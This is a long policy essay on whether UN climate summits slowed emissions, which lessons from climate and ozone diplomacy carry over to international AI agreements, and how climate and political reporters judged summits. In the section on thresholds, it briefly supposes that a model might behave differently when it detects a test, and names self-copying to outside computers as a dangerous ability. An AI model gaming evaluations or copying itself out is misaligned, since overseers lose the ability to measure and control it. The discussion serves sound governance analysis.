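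People who credit the COPs with slowing emissions look instead at the growth rate. Emissions grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year after that. At the earlier rate, they would have reached about 64 billion tonnes in 2025 instead of 58.4 billion. Projected warming has fallen by more than 1°C since the Paris Agreement, and UNEP finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions. Hajja Naseem, a former climate minister of the Maldives, saw even the disappointing agreement at COP30 as "a testament that the Paris Agreement is working", because countries could still agree on something in a hostile political climate.

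These two cases mostly use different baselines. Mann compares the result with the ideal, and by that standard anything above 1.5°C is a failure, even if the COPs prevented a full degree of warming. Those who point to the slower growth compare the result with a world that carried on as before. With the generous baseline above, Paris achieved almost half of what was possible, and both sides can use that figure to support their case.

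It is harder to measure how much of the slowdown the COPs caused, because some of it would have happened without them. Wind and solar power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts, largely because of German subsidies and Chinese factories that both began before the Paris Agreement. China's economy has also slowed, and the pandemic temporarily held emissions down.

The Paris conference's influence on later policy is fairly clear in one case. Governments there asked the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, for a report on 1.5°C of warming. The report, published in 2018, concluded that limiting warming to that level would require carbon dioxide emissions to reach net zero around the middle of the century, and governments began to adopt that target. The share of global emissions covered by net-zero pledges rose from zero in 2015 to about 70% in 2025, according to IISD. A pledge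 for 2050 is easy to make and is only an output until policies follow, but without the conference far fewer governments would probably have chosen the same goal at the same time.

The evidence for more recent progress is much weaker. Under pledge and review, each round of targets is supposed to be stricter than the one before. Climate Action Tracker finds that collective action has "essentially stalled for five consecutive years", and that the targets for 2035 did not meaningfully improve the outlook. UNEP's most optimistic warming projection has also changed little. The Brussels Times reports that it was 2.2°C before the Glasgow COP in 2021 and is 2.1°C now. Projected warming did fall, and the COPs very likely deserve some of the credit, but most of the improvement came in the first years after Paris.

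Susan Biniaz, a former US climate negotiator, went to COP30 with three narrower tests, which she describes in the Perry World House collection. She wanted countries to agree on something by consensus, to respond robustly to the gap between their targets and 1.5°C, and to announce and advance practical action that the Paris Agreement had encouraged. She judged that they failed the second. COP31 would pass her first test, but only because of the 36 lesser decisions. It would fail the second again, since governments adopted neither the pact nor the programme for faster cuts. The third takes longer to judge, because the effects of a scheme announced in November won't appear in any country's emissions inventory for at least a year.

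## What analysts take from climate diplomacy for AI

Writers who want international rules for AI often look to the climate talks, some for a model and others for a warning. Route Fifty's *AI is moving fast. Climate policy provides valuable lessons* (2025) recommends a framework for AI similar to the one for climate, partly because climate governance gave people a place to debate responsibilities and solutions in public. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* uses the climate crisis as its main example of how badly governments handle problems they can only solve together. With narrower lessons, it is easier to test whether climate history supports them and whether they would hold for AI.

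### Starting talks before the science is settled

In *After Paris*, published six days after the Paris AI summit, Perlo (2025) urged governments to open serious negotiations on a binding AI agreement at the next summit, even though experts disagreed about the risks. He points out that governments began the talks that produced the Kyoto Protocol at the first COP in 1995, years before there was strong scientific agreement that humans were causing climate change. He wants leaders to draft text now so that they have an agreement ready if severe risks become real. Governments opened no such talks at the next summit, held in New Delhi a year later.

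The history mostly supports Perlo, though climate negotiators had more scientific agreement to work from than he suggests. The IPCC had published its first report in 1990, and scientists agreed that carbon dioxide traps heat. They disagreed about how much warming would follow and how soon. AI experts disagree about the more basic question of whether AI could threaten human existence. Perlo himself contrasts Yoshua Bengio, who thinks it could, with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who called such claims "complete B.S."

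In *What exactly would an international AI treaty say*, David Manheim argues that negotiators can leave the rules for later if they already share a goal. In 2021, countries agreed that they urgently needed a pandemic treaty but not on what it should achieve, and by his account they ended up with a mishmash and no real commitments. The nuclear powers disagreed about almost every detail, but they wanted to avoid a nuclear war and signed a long series of treaties. Governments don't yet share a goal for AI. They wrote mainly about preventing catastrophe at Bletchley and mainly about spreading access in New Delhi.

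In a type of treaty called a framework convention, governments first agree on general aims and set up institutions, then add protocols with specific duties. The 1992 climate convention is one, and Kyoto was a protocol to it. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, examine the same two steps for AI, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others for a convention with nine possible protocols. The risk is that governments stop after the first step. The Council of Europe's AI treaty is also a framework convention. According to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), 18 countries and the EU had signed it, but it was still not binding in March 2026, about a year and a half after it opened for signature.

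### Signing only what legislatures will accept

Perlo blames the Kyoto negotiators for misjudging what the US Senate would ratify. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so a president can sign one that will never bind the country. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* raises the same worry about the Council of Europe treaty, which the United States had signed but the Senate had not approved. It also warns that the countries contributing most to AI risk may stay out.

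This reading of Kyoto is correct, but following it makes an agreement easier for the United States to leave. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement kept the emissions targets non-binding, largely so that Barack Obama could join without a Senate vote. That also allowed Donald Trump to withdraw without one, which he has done twice. The next president could drop a deal between Trump and Xi on AI just as easily.

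Josephine Schwab, who has written about what AI governance can learn from climate, concludes that there should be a penalty for leaving an agreement. She suggests that countries outside an AI treaty could lose access to markets or face legal liability. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, is more concerned with getting governments to join. Governments may quickly change their view of AI's risks and benefits, so they will probably want to be able to leave. He recommends four months' notice, about the time it took to complete the fastest-built frontier data centre to date, so that signatories could respond if an outside country began to catch up. The two ideas are compatible, since a treaty can allow a country to leave and still penalise it for doing so. But if the United States or China wanted to leave, the other would have to impose most of any penalty strong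 enough to prevent it.

### Letting governments set their own targets

Harvard International Review attributes the Paris Agreement's wide membership to countries setting their own targets, but says this also lets a government promise little and rely on other countries' emissions cuts. Other governments may hesitate to criticise it because they have missed targets of their own.

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments already follow half of this system, because each sets its own risk thresholds, but their commitments lack a joint review. A summit host could add one fairly easily by having outside experts compare all the companies' frameworks before each meeting.

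An AI review would be a much weaker tool than its climate counterpart. UNEP can add China's target to Brazil's because both can be expressed in tonnes of emissions, but nobody can add one company's threshold for biological weapons to another's for cyberattacks. A country that halves its emissions also halves its contribution to warming, whatever its neighbours do. But if nine AI developers are careful and a tenth releases a model that helps someone make a pathogen, the care of the other nine may make very little difference. Reviewers of AI should therefore look for the weakest framework, whereas climate reviewers can reasonably look at the total.

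### Keeping scientists apart from negotiators

Most experts who compare climate with AI prefer a scientific body like the IPCC to a treaty, according to Harvard International Review. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls the IPCC a blueprint for assessing AI risk. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds several proposals that would combine the IPCC's functions with those of nuclear, aviation and physics institutions.

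Some of what analysts take from climate diplomacy rests on a slightly idealised view of the IPCC. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* says the IPCC makes "policy-relevant recommendations", but it describes options and their likely effects without recommending any. It is also not fully separate from the negotiators, because governments approve its summaries line by line. This slows the work and can weaken the wording, but a government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dispute it at the next COP. The UN's AI panel doesn't need this approval, so governments can dispute its findings more easily.

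Governments have already largely followed this advice, with the UN panel and Bengio's report. The climate record suggests they should not expect too much from it. According to Perlo, the evidence of human responsibility for climate change was extremely strong by 2001, but emissions kept rising for two decades.

### The Montreal Protocol and measurable thresholds

The most hopeful precedent is the effort to protect ozone, a gas high in the atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet light. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. Governments signed a framework convention in Vienna in March 1985, but it required no cuts. Two months later British scientists reported a "hole" in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which took effect in January 1989.

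The Montreal Protocol began with eight chemicals. Negotiators weighted each by how much it damages the ozone layer compared with a standard CFC. A country's consumption is its production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical multiplied by its weight. A country using 100 tonnes of CFC-113, which has a weight of 0.8, counts as using 80 tonnes. Industrialised countries had to freeze their CFC consumption at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries got ten extra years and, later, money to help them comply. Members had to report their figures every year and stop importing the chemicals from countries outside the treaty.

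The Montreal Protocol worked extremely well. The International Science Council's *Happy birthday to the Montreal Protocol* notes that every country has ratified it. It now covers nearly 100 chemicals, according to a UNEP count cited in Longterm Wiki's *Montreal Protocol*, and GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* reports a 98% fall in production.

Schwab attributes this success to specific, measurable indicators that scientists gave policymakers. She proposes a legal equivalent for AI that would bar the sale of any model that reaches a dangerous level on an agreed test. *The AI Action Summit and beyond*, an article by civil society writers published before the Paris summit, likewise recommended that working groups define thresholds and "red lines".

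The indicators did matter, but the 50% cut was a compromise between negotiators rather than a figure scientists derived from a known danger point. Researchers were still arguing about what caused the Antarctic ozone hole when negotiators agreed to it. In 1990, when the evidence was firmer, governments replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out. Montreal therefore also supports Perlo's advice to start early better than Kyoto does, because governments picked something they could count, set a limit they could all accept, and tightened it later.

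The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol had advantages that AI negotiators lack. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists agreement on the risk, available substitutes and financial help for poorer countries. Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* emphasises the companies that developed and sold the substitutes, and so had a reason to want the treaty. The US Senate approved it by 83 votes to 0. *The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol* argues that the treaty's lessons are hard to transfer even to climate change, which is much more similar to ozone depletion than AI is.

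### Keeping a permanent staff

The civil society writers also suggested permanent staff or a coordination arm for the AI summits, and Velasco and colleagues proposed a small core team. The climate convention's secretariat in Bonn has several hundred employees. It receives countries' emissions inventories and keeps their targets in a public registry, which lets outsiders calculate an emissions gap.

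A secretariat can remind governments of their promises, but it can't make them agree to new ones. The UN climate secretariat in Bonn, with all its staff, could not rescue the Antalya Pact. But governments do forget promises made at AI summits, and two or three people keeping a list could have followed up on the Seoul plan for risk thresholds.

Climate diplomacy is a less useful guide to choosing hosts. Velasco and colleagues recommend that countries bid within their regions to host AI summits, partly following the COP model, but note that bids can create political tension. Australia and Türkiye both wanted to host COP31 and settled the matter only at COP30, a year before the meeting.

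### Doubts about the whole comparison

Schwab listed her lessons in reply to a reader who works on climate. The reader thought many of her parallels were true but found little in them to act on, and saw them mainly as evidence that people handle fast-moving, politicised problems badly. Schwab agreed that her original essay was more a diagnosis than a plan, and conceded that fast progress makes capability benchmarks hard to set.

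*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that most global problems get easier to solve as the damage mounts, because countries can see the harm done by failing to cooperate. But a race to build human-level AI offers the winner an enormous prize and may end before the losses are visible. If this is right, the patience that eventually worked in climate talks would be a mistake with AI.

Aaron Scher uses the history more cautiously in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* Scher, who has proposed a treaty to stop that development, cites the Montreal Protocol and the weapons treaties only to show that governments have done parts of what he proposes before. Those precedents can support this modest claim even if the problems they addressed have little else in common with AI.

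### How AI differs from greenhouse gases

Control of frontier AI is far more concentrated than greenhouse gas emissions are. The United States and China produce roughly 40% of those emissions but have a far larger share of the computing power in the biggest AI supercomputers, and a handful of companies train the leading models. This should make agreement easier, because fewer parties have to agree. The CFC business was similarly concentrated, with one American company, DuPont, making about a quarter of the world's supply. But neither country can be left out of an AI agreement. Other countries went ahead with Kyoto without the United States and still cut some emissions, whereas an AI agreement without the United States would leave out most of the leading developers.

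National security is a bigger obstacle. Perlo acknowledges that the dispute over China's climate duties never involved fears like those behind the AI race. Governments can estimate a rival's emissions from fuel sales and satellites, but to check how it trains AI, they might need to see inside data centres that its armed forces rely on. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that restraint is nevertheless the rational choice for both the US and China. Their sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that limits on frontier development can be verified and independently audited. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. These are arms control ideas, and Finke notes that states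 accepted nuclear inspections, an unprecedented intrusion at the time, because they strongly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. Few governments seem to believe as strongly that the risks of AI are unacceptable.

Rivals can change their minds, though. A climate campaigner admits in *Notes from the other existential risk* that many people in the movement were mostly wrong about China. They saw it as a wrecker after the Copenhagen summit, but it now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels. However, China stood to gain a growing industry from cheap clean power, and it isn't clear what China or the United States would gain commercially from limiting its AI.

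The last difference, and probably the hardest to overcome, is that AI companies sell the same ability that creates the risk. A model that is good at finding flaws in software is useful both to people who repair them and to people who use them to break in. By contrast, nobody buys electricity for the carbon dioxide, so a power company loses nothing by generating power another way if the cost is the same, and DuPont could sell a different refrigerant. The closest equivalent for AI would be an equally capable system with proven safety. Finke discusses a proposal to build AI with mathematical guarantees of safety, but nobody has done this for a frontier model.

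### No AI counterpart to a tonne of carbon dioxide

Climate negotiators can argue about who should cut emissions and by how much because they agree on what they are counting. AI negotiators have two main candidates for a unit of measurement, but neither gives them the same basis for negotiation.

One quantity a treaty could limit is the computing power used to train a model. Finke assumes a treaty that caps it, and the World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) proposes tradable permits for frontier computing, with random audits and rising penalties. Computing power is physical and fairly easy to count, but the same amount can train a more capable model as methods improve. A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted today, by contrast, warms the planet about as much as one emitted in 1992. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability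 by two-thirds each year, then after two years a company could stay under the same cap and build a model that would once have needed nine times as much computing. Finke accepts that AI would keep improving under a cap for this reason.

The other candidate is ability. METR publishes time horizons for AI agents. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an agent is predicted to complete with a given reliability. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert ten hours.

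This is the closest thing to a common scale, but people dispute what it shows:

- Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For the systems, tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold rises.
- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under different assumptions. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way.
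- Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's results with data from inside companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

Even a perfect measure of a model's time horizon would show what the model can do, not the harm it causes. A tonne of carbon dioxide contributes directly to climate change, but a longer time horizon could mean more medical research, more cyberattacks or both. Finke describes a general trade-off in choosing the conditions for lifting a limit on AI. A treaty needs conditions that capture the danger and can be verified, but the ones that best capture the danger are usually the hardest to verify.

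### The mismatch of speed

Governments took twenty years to get from the first COP to the Paris Agreement. Perlo considers the argument that this pace matched a problem that also developed slowly. The argument has some merit, because emissions grew by only about 40% over the whole period. Governments that failed to agree at one COP could try again a year later, when the problem was nearly the same.

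Negotiators working on AI would not face the same problem. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the length of task that an AI can complete would double about 3.3 times between two yearly summits, which is roughly a tenfold increase. The next table applies the same rate to other intervals.

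| Interval | Length | Growth in time horizon at the current rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chernobyl accident to a treaty in force on reporting nuclear accidents (1986) | 6 months | 3 times |
| Formal talks on the Montreal Protocol (1986–87) | 9 months | 6 times |
| One yearly summit to the next | 12 months | 10 times |
| New Delhi summit to Geneva summit (2026–27) | 16 months | 22 times |
| Vienna Convention to Montreal Protocol (1985–87) | 30 months | 320 times |
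| First COP to Paris Agreement (1995–2015) | 20 years | Too large to mean anything |

The lower rows assume that the current rate continues, which is not certain. The growth also doesn't measure danger, and Fithian's result is a reason not to treat each tenfold rise as an equal step. But the argument doesn't depend on precise figures. Even if growth were only threefold a year, delegates in Geneva would still be dealing with much more capable systems than delegates saw in New Delhi.

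The best reply, shown in the upper rows, is that countries have sometimes agreed treaties quickly. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments agreed by September to notify each other of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, and the treaty took effect in October. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests in under two weeks. These examples are more encouraging for something like the US-China incident channel than for a limit on AI itself. Governments gave up very little by agreeing to report accidents. The test ban followed years of failed talks, and the negotiators finished quickly partly because they left out underground tests, for which they could not agree on inspections.

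Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Chernobyl fits that view, but Covid fits it much less well, because governments took about four years to adopt the pandemic treaty even though the disease had killed millions of people. A crisis probably helps most when governments already know what they want to sign, which is a good reason to follow Perlo's advice to draft early.

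The Montreal negotiators also saved time by letting members vote to tighten limits on chemicals the protocol already covers, without sending a new treaty to every parliament. An AI treaty would need something similar, with a body that could revise the treaty's tests within weeks. But the current US government rejects that kind of delegated authority.

### Which lessons survive

| Lesson | What changes with AI | Does it survive? |
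| --- | --- | --- |
| Start binding talks early | Delay costs more, but governments don't share a goal | Yes, for narrow risks |
| Sign only what legislatures will accept | Security fears narrow what they will accept | Yes, as a limit on ambition |
| Let governments set targets and review them together | No common unit; one careless developer can undo the rest | Only as a way to compare and disclose |
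| Keep a separate scientific body | Companies hold much of the evidence | Yes, if it gets access |
| Agree measurable thresholds in advance | Tests go out of date quickly | Yes, with fast revision |
| Build a permanent secretariat | Very little | Yes, but the gain is modest |
| Make leaving costly | Hard to impose on the United States or China | Mostly for smaller countries |

The case for thresholds is the strongest, despite the trouble with units. The result of a pass-or-fail test for one dangerous ability, such as whether a model can copy itself to outside computers without help, doesn't have to be added to other results. Thresholds also suit the speed of AI development better than a timetable does, because the rule applies on the day a model fails, whether or not a summit is due. Developers could still tune a model to the test, and a model might behave differently if it detected the test,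 so testers would need to keep some methods secret and change them often.

The Montreal Protocol's narrow scope is also worth copying. Velasco and colleagues attribute part of its success to how clearly that scope was defined, and one expert interviewed by GESDA thinks it calls into question treating climate change as a single integrated problem. For AI, that would mean starting with one risk that the American and Chinese governments both fear, probably criminals' use of AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and leaving military uses and the general pace of development for later. People who worry most about losing control of AI would reasonably object that this puts off the largest danger. The ozone negotiators also left most of the problem for later, but substitutes for the harmful chemicals were already being developed, and the ozone hole grew slowly enough that they had time to return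 to the rest.

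## How climate correspondents and political reporters judge the same summit

Most people learn from the news whether a summit succeeded, and that judgment can depend on the reporter's desk. Specialist reporters cover one subject, such as climate, continuously, while general reporters work for political, diplomatic or general news desks and cover the subject when it makes news. Climate summits offer the best comparison because reporters have judged them for three decades and researchers have analysed thousands of the articles.

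In the autumn of 2021, as Britain hosted COP26 in Glasgow, two British specialists complained about such verdicts. Fiona Harvey, the Guardian's environment correspondent, said that people had labelled the 2009 Copenhagen summit a failure although countries such as the United States and China had agreed there for the first time to cut their emissions. She warned against calling Glasgow either a "triumph or disaster", according to Tobitt (2021), in *Don’t report COP26 as ‘triumph or disaster’*. (Harvey was a little generous to Copenhagen. China had promised only to cut its emissions per unit of economic output, so its total could keep rising.)

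Geoffrey Lean, who had reported on the environment for about 50 years, blamed political reporters more directly in *Veteran environment reporter’s plea to editors* (2021). He feared that they would set the agenda in Glasgow, override the specialists on their own papers and oversimplify the result as a success or failure.

But the verdicts on Copenhagen don't divide neatly between climate correspondents and political reporters. *Taking a step back* (Henson, 2010) collected several of them. The Financial Times, where Harvey was then environment correspondent, called the summit a "fiasco", and the Guardian wrote "Copenhagen ends in failure". The Economist judged it less harshly, because China and other developing countries had agreed in principle to international monitoring of emissions. James Murray, who edits a news site on green business, argued in *Copenhagen was horribly disappointing,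 but it was not an unmitigated failure* that the summit had been more of a success than a failure for green companies.

Harvey may well have disagreed with her own newspaper, since editorial and headline writers often supply the verdict that readers remember. But a newspaper with a good climate correspondent still called Copenhagen a failure.

### Whom reporters talk to

Delegates from almost 200 countries negotiate at a COP, mostly in private and over obscure wording. Lean remembered a 1981 environmental negotiation that broke down over the position of a comma. No reporter can follow everything, so each relies on people inside the talks. A specialist who has attended many COPs knows some of the delegates and can check one country's account against another's. A political reporter mostly knows ministers and advisers from home. Lean expected British political reporters in Glasgow to rely on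 a few familiar sources, nearly all in the British government.

A government usually describes a summit by what it asked for and got. A reporter who hears only from that government may judge the summit without learning what other countries gave up, or that the announcement had been made before.

Companies take advantage of the same weakness. Emiliya Mychasuk, then climate editor of the Financial Times, told the panel where Harvey spoke that firms "try to go around the expert reporter" to a colleague who knows less about climate.

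In *Moment of Hope, Mode of Realism*, Kunelius and Eide (2012) counted 5,522 people quoted in coverage of the Copenhagen climate summit by two newspapers from each of 19 countries. National politicians and officials made up 38% of them, scientists 14%, and people from the UN and other international bodies 10%.

*Australian media coverage of two pivotal climate change summits* (Lidberg, 2018) examined whom two Australian newspapers quoted first in each article. The share of these sources from Australian politics fell from 55% at Copenhagen to 30% at Paris in 2015, while the share from foreign politics rose from 4% to 21%. Lidberg also interviewed five Australian reporters, three of whom had covered Copenhagen too, before and after the Paris summit. Two reporters described an even split between Australian and overseas sources, and a third had used mainly overseas ones. One said that when people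 accused India of holding up the talks, a reporter needed to speak to Indian negotiators.

The interviews fit Lean's account well, but the fall from 55% to 30% has at least one other likely cause. On 1 December 2009, the first day of Lidberg's Copenhagen sample, Australia's main opposition party replaced its leader after a fight over carbon trading. Domestic politicians would have dominated the climate news that month no matter which reporters covered it.

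Specialists' contacts are biased too. Lean admitted that their view is "partial (sometimes in both senses)", meaning incomplete and one-sided. For example, a delegate who has spent ten years on one paragraph is unlikely to tell a reporter that it doesn't matter.

### What they compare the result with

Reporters also choose different baselines. Someone who covers every COP naturally compares the new text with last year's. Justin Worland, who covers climate for TIME, compared Glasgow with Paris in an interview for the World Economic Forum's *COP26* (2021). He recalled that small, vulnerable countries got the 1.5°C goal into the Paris text when most of the discussion was about 2°C, and that nobody could have known then how much this would change. He thought the mention of fossil fuels in the Glasgow text might have similar effects later.

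He has turned out to be partly right. The Dubai decision on "transitioning away from fossil fuels" came two years later, though governments have made little progress on it since. A specialist would first notice that the earlier phrase led to this stronger one, while a general reporter might reasonably dismiss the change in wording.

A reporter who covers only one summit is more likely to compare the result with the size of the problem, or with what the organisers said beforehand. Changing the comparison is enough to reverse the verdict on the Copenhagen summit.

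| Baseline | Copenhagen's result |
| --- | --- |
| The previous agreement | Progress, because China had no target under Kyoto and the United States never ratified its own |
| Expectations before the summit | Failure, because governments did not agree a binding treaty |
| The cuts needed to stay below 2°C | Failure, because the pledges were much too small |
| No summit at all | Uncertain, because some countries might have made the same pledges anyway |

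After the Glasgow climate summit, the British journal The Political Quarterly published an argument for the last baseline. That baseline is the fairest test of a summit and the hardest for journalists to apply on the closing night.

Newspapers had helped set the expectations that Copenhagen failed to meet. Before the summit, 56 papers in 46 countries published a shared editorial, started by the Guardian, that demanded decisive action. Kunelius and Eide found that much of the early coverage was similarly hopeful, but that by the end "collapse", "failure" and "fiasco" were common descriptions of the outcome. A paper that had told readers the summit was the world's decisive moment would have found it hard to present a short political accord as a modest step forward.

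### Deadlines and the demand for a verdict

Specialists can also judge an announcement faster, which matters because reporters at a COP often have to file several stories a day. In Glasgow, the British government released some of its biggest announcements under embargo until about 10:30 at night, often without details, according to reporters quoted in Majid's *COP26* (2021). One experienced agency reporter spent much of the summit answering messages from colleagues who wanted to know what an announcement meant, many of whom asked, "How much of this is new?"

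Experience didn't completely solve the problem. The Guardian asked for the full list of countries in a coal deal and the exact terms they had agreed to. Harvey wrote that some answers came at 7pm, close to the first print deadline, others at 10pm, and more clarifications at 5am the next day. Some news outlets had to correct their reports of the deal. Harvey partly excused the government, because some countries always sign at the last minute.

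Editors press for a verdict as soon as a summit closes. "Countries strengthened some paragraphs and postponed others" is usually accurate but makes a poor headline. Political reporters are used to judging events quickly, such as a budget or a leaders' debate, and they often outrank the specialists. Robbins and Wheatley (2021) interviewed 13 environment reporters in the United States, Britain and Ireland for *Complexity, Objectivity, and Shifting Roles*. Some felt that they did the routine work all year, which Matt McGrath of the BBC called the "grind", and that political reporters then came in to cover dramatic events such as climate conferences.

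General reporters may then miss what happens next. About 4,000 journalists attended Copenhagen, but about 2,000 went to the following year's COP in Cancún, according to preliminary UN figures reported by the Columbia Journalism Review. The number from Western countries fell especially sharply. In Cancún, governments formally adopted much of what they had only taken note of in Copenhagen, but half as many reporters were there to revise the earlier verdict. Attendance returned to about 4,000 for Paris, according to the Reuters Institute's *How is the media reporting climate change?* (2015).

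Readers may also get a verdict without the information they need to check it. The Paris summit negotiations depended on how to divide responsibility between rich and poor countries and on help for countries facing irreparable losses. In a review of American print coverage of the summit, Brookings found only five articles that dealt with the first issue and one on the second.

### Glasgow and the claims of success

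Piers Forster, a climate scientist, and Richard Black, a former BBC environment journalist, wrote in The Conversation that British political journalists had repeated the government's claims that the Glasgow climate summit was a success. They argued that supportive newspapers had tied the summit to Boris Johnson's personal powers of persuasion for months, which made it very hard to report that it had failed. Critics more often accuse general reporters of being too quick to call a summit a failure.

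The Sunday Times reported that the UN had warned of 2.7°C of warming before the summit and that experts now suggested the agreements "would lower this to 1.8°C". But the 1.8°C figure assumed that every country would keep every pledge, including promises to reach net zero decades later, while the 2.7°C figure left those long-term promises out.

UNEP's most optimistic projection before the summit, which did count net-zero pledges, was 2.2°C. A like-for-like comparison therefore gives an improvement of about 0.4°C, not 0.9°C, and some of that may come from switching to another team's model. Two days later, other headlines gave a figure of more than 2.4°C, which assumed that countries would meet their 2030 targets and do nothing more. People who read both stories could easily have mistaken this difference in assumptions for a collapse of the summit.

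Two other claims from the first week fared badly when specialists examined them:

- President Biden said that a pledge on methane could reduce warming by about 0.2°C. Independent analysts estimated less than 0.04°C.
- The British hosts announced that 23 countries had for the first time promised to phase out coal power. Ten of them weren't using any.

Forster and Black suspected that the government had scheduled these announcements for the first week partly so it could claim success even if the formal negotiations went badly. Political reporters who focused on the host had plenty to report before delegates had agreed on anything. BusinessGreen, the site Murray edits, had objected to treating the summit as a British event, since it belonged to the UN and every country taking part.

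Robert Peston, political editor of the broadcaster ITV, called the outcome of COP26 in Glasgow "amazing". *The West Botched Cop26, Then Blamed China* (2021), published by the left-wing British outlet Novara Media, contrasts this with the reaction of people its writer met at the summit, none of whom used that word. But the political commentator Andrew Grice took almost the opposite view from Peston in *Boris Johnson’s spin did not live up to reality at Cop26* (2021), calling Johnson's claim of success on "coal, cars, cash and trees" overstated. Political journalists disagreed about Glasgow, as climate specialists had about Copenhagen.

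General reporters overrate some summits and underrate others, possibly because they depend on their home governments for information. In 2021, British political reporters got much of their information from their own government, which was hosting the summit and needed a triumph. Kunelius and Eide found that after Copenhagen, newspapers from the main countries that had drafted the final accord often called it a success. These included The New York Times and China's Xinhua Daily, which rarely agree. Disappointment was greatest in countries whose leaders had been left out of the final bargaining.

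National newspapers don't always adopt their government's view of a summit. Gordon Brown, then the British prime minister, said of Copenhagen that "we have come a long way", yet leading British papers called it a failure. A government can influence how the press at home judges a summit, but it probably needs friendly newspapers or a believable story.

### What general reporters add

Specialist reporters have good reasons to think that summits matter. Their careers depend on the subject, they have known some of the negotiators for years, and they have learned to see meaning in changes of wording that others would miss. Robbins and Wheatley cite earlier research in which critics called environment reporters "Greens with press passes". They also cite findings that these reporters often have more contact with rivals covering the same subject than with colleagues in their own newsroom. If so,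 specialists who agree about a summit may not have judged it independently.

Most of the reporters Robbins and Wheatley interviewed firmly denied being activists. Harvey said that campaign groups, "the people who think of themselves as the angels", should get the same scrutiny as an oil company. That is a good rule for guarding against sympathy for campaigners, but a reporter who is sceptical of every delegation can still be attached to the negotiations themselves and overestimate their importance.

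Lean's own writing on Copenhagen may be an example. Before the summit, much of the world's press declared that there was no hope of a worthwhile deal. Lean called the panic "premature" in a column listed on Grist's *Articles by Geoffrey Lean*. The summit produced no binding treaty, as the general press had expected, but Lean was right that the talks weren't dead.

A general reporter is more likely than a specialist to ask whether a summit matters, which is the question most readers would ask first. Specialists can stop asking it after covering many COPs. Political reporters are also better placed than climate specialists to judge whether a government can deliver what it promised. In January 2010, a month after the Copenhagen summit, Henson pointed out that any binding American pledge depended on Congress, where a climate bill had passed the House but not the Senate. The Senate never passed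 it.

Knowing how a government handles the press helps too. The agency reporter quoted by Majid said that British journalists were used to this style of announcement from Johnson's government, while the foreign press was "bewildered". A British political reporter who knew nothing about methane might therefore have been more suspicious of a late-night press release than a foreign climate correspondent would have been.

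Many newsrooms no longer clearly separate climate correspondents from political reporters. Marc Daalder, a senior political reporter in New Zealand who also covers climate, told the public broadcaster RNZ (2021) that coverage of COP26 had concentrated on process and missed how serious the subject was. Specialists would probably agree with him, though many political reporters write about little except process. The Reuters Institute's *Journalism at COP26* recommends that every desk, from politics to sport, cover climate, which would create more reporters who, like him, combine climate with another subject. Even Lean welcomed the political reporters' interest, but he wanted editors to listen to their specialists as well.

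### What the studies compare

Researchers have studied climate summit coverage extensively, but they have mostly compared countries or news outlets.

The Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford analysed Copenhagen coverage in 12 countries, using one upmarket and one popular newspaper from each. Fewer than a tenth of the articles were mainly about science, and nearly 80% gave science less than 10% of their space, according to the institute's *Marked differences between countries in reporting of climate change* (2010). James Painter, who led the study, thought reporters had missed an obvious opportunity. Michael Schudson and Julia Sonnevend replied in CJR's *The Climate for Science Reporting* that Copenhagen was a policy meeting, so there was no reason to expect most stories to be about science. They are right about the meeting's purpose, but readers still need some science to tell whether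 a promised emissions cut is large or small.

*Something Old, Something New* (Painter, Erviti and colleagues, 2016) compared coverage of the Paris summit in traditional newspapers with coverage in Huffington Post, Vice and BuzzFeed. All except Vice quoted politicians, campaigners, scientists and businesses in similar proportions. But almost half of Huffington Post's coverage took an environmental activist's perspective, compared with 12% or less elsewhere, largely because outside bloggers wrote so much of it. This is indirect evidence that the kind of writer affects the coverage, although bloggers with a cause are very different from climate correspondents or political reporters.

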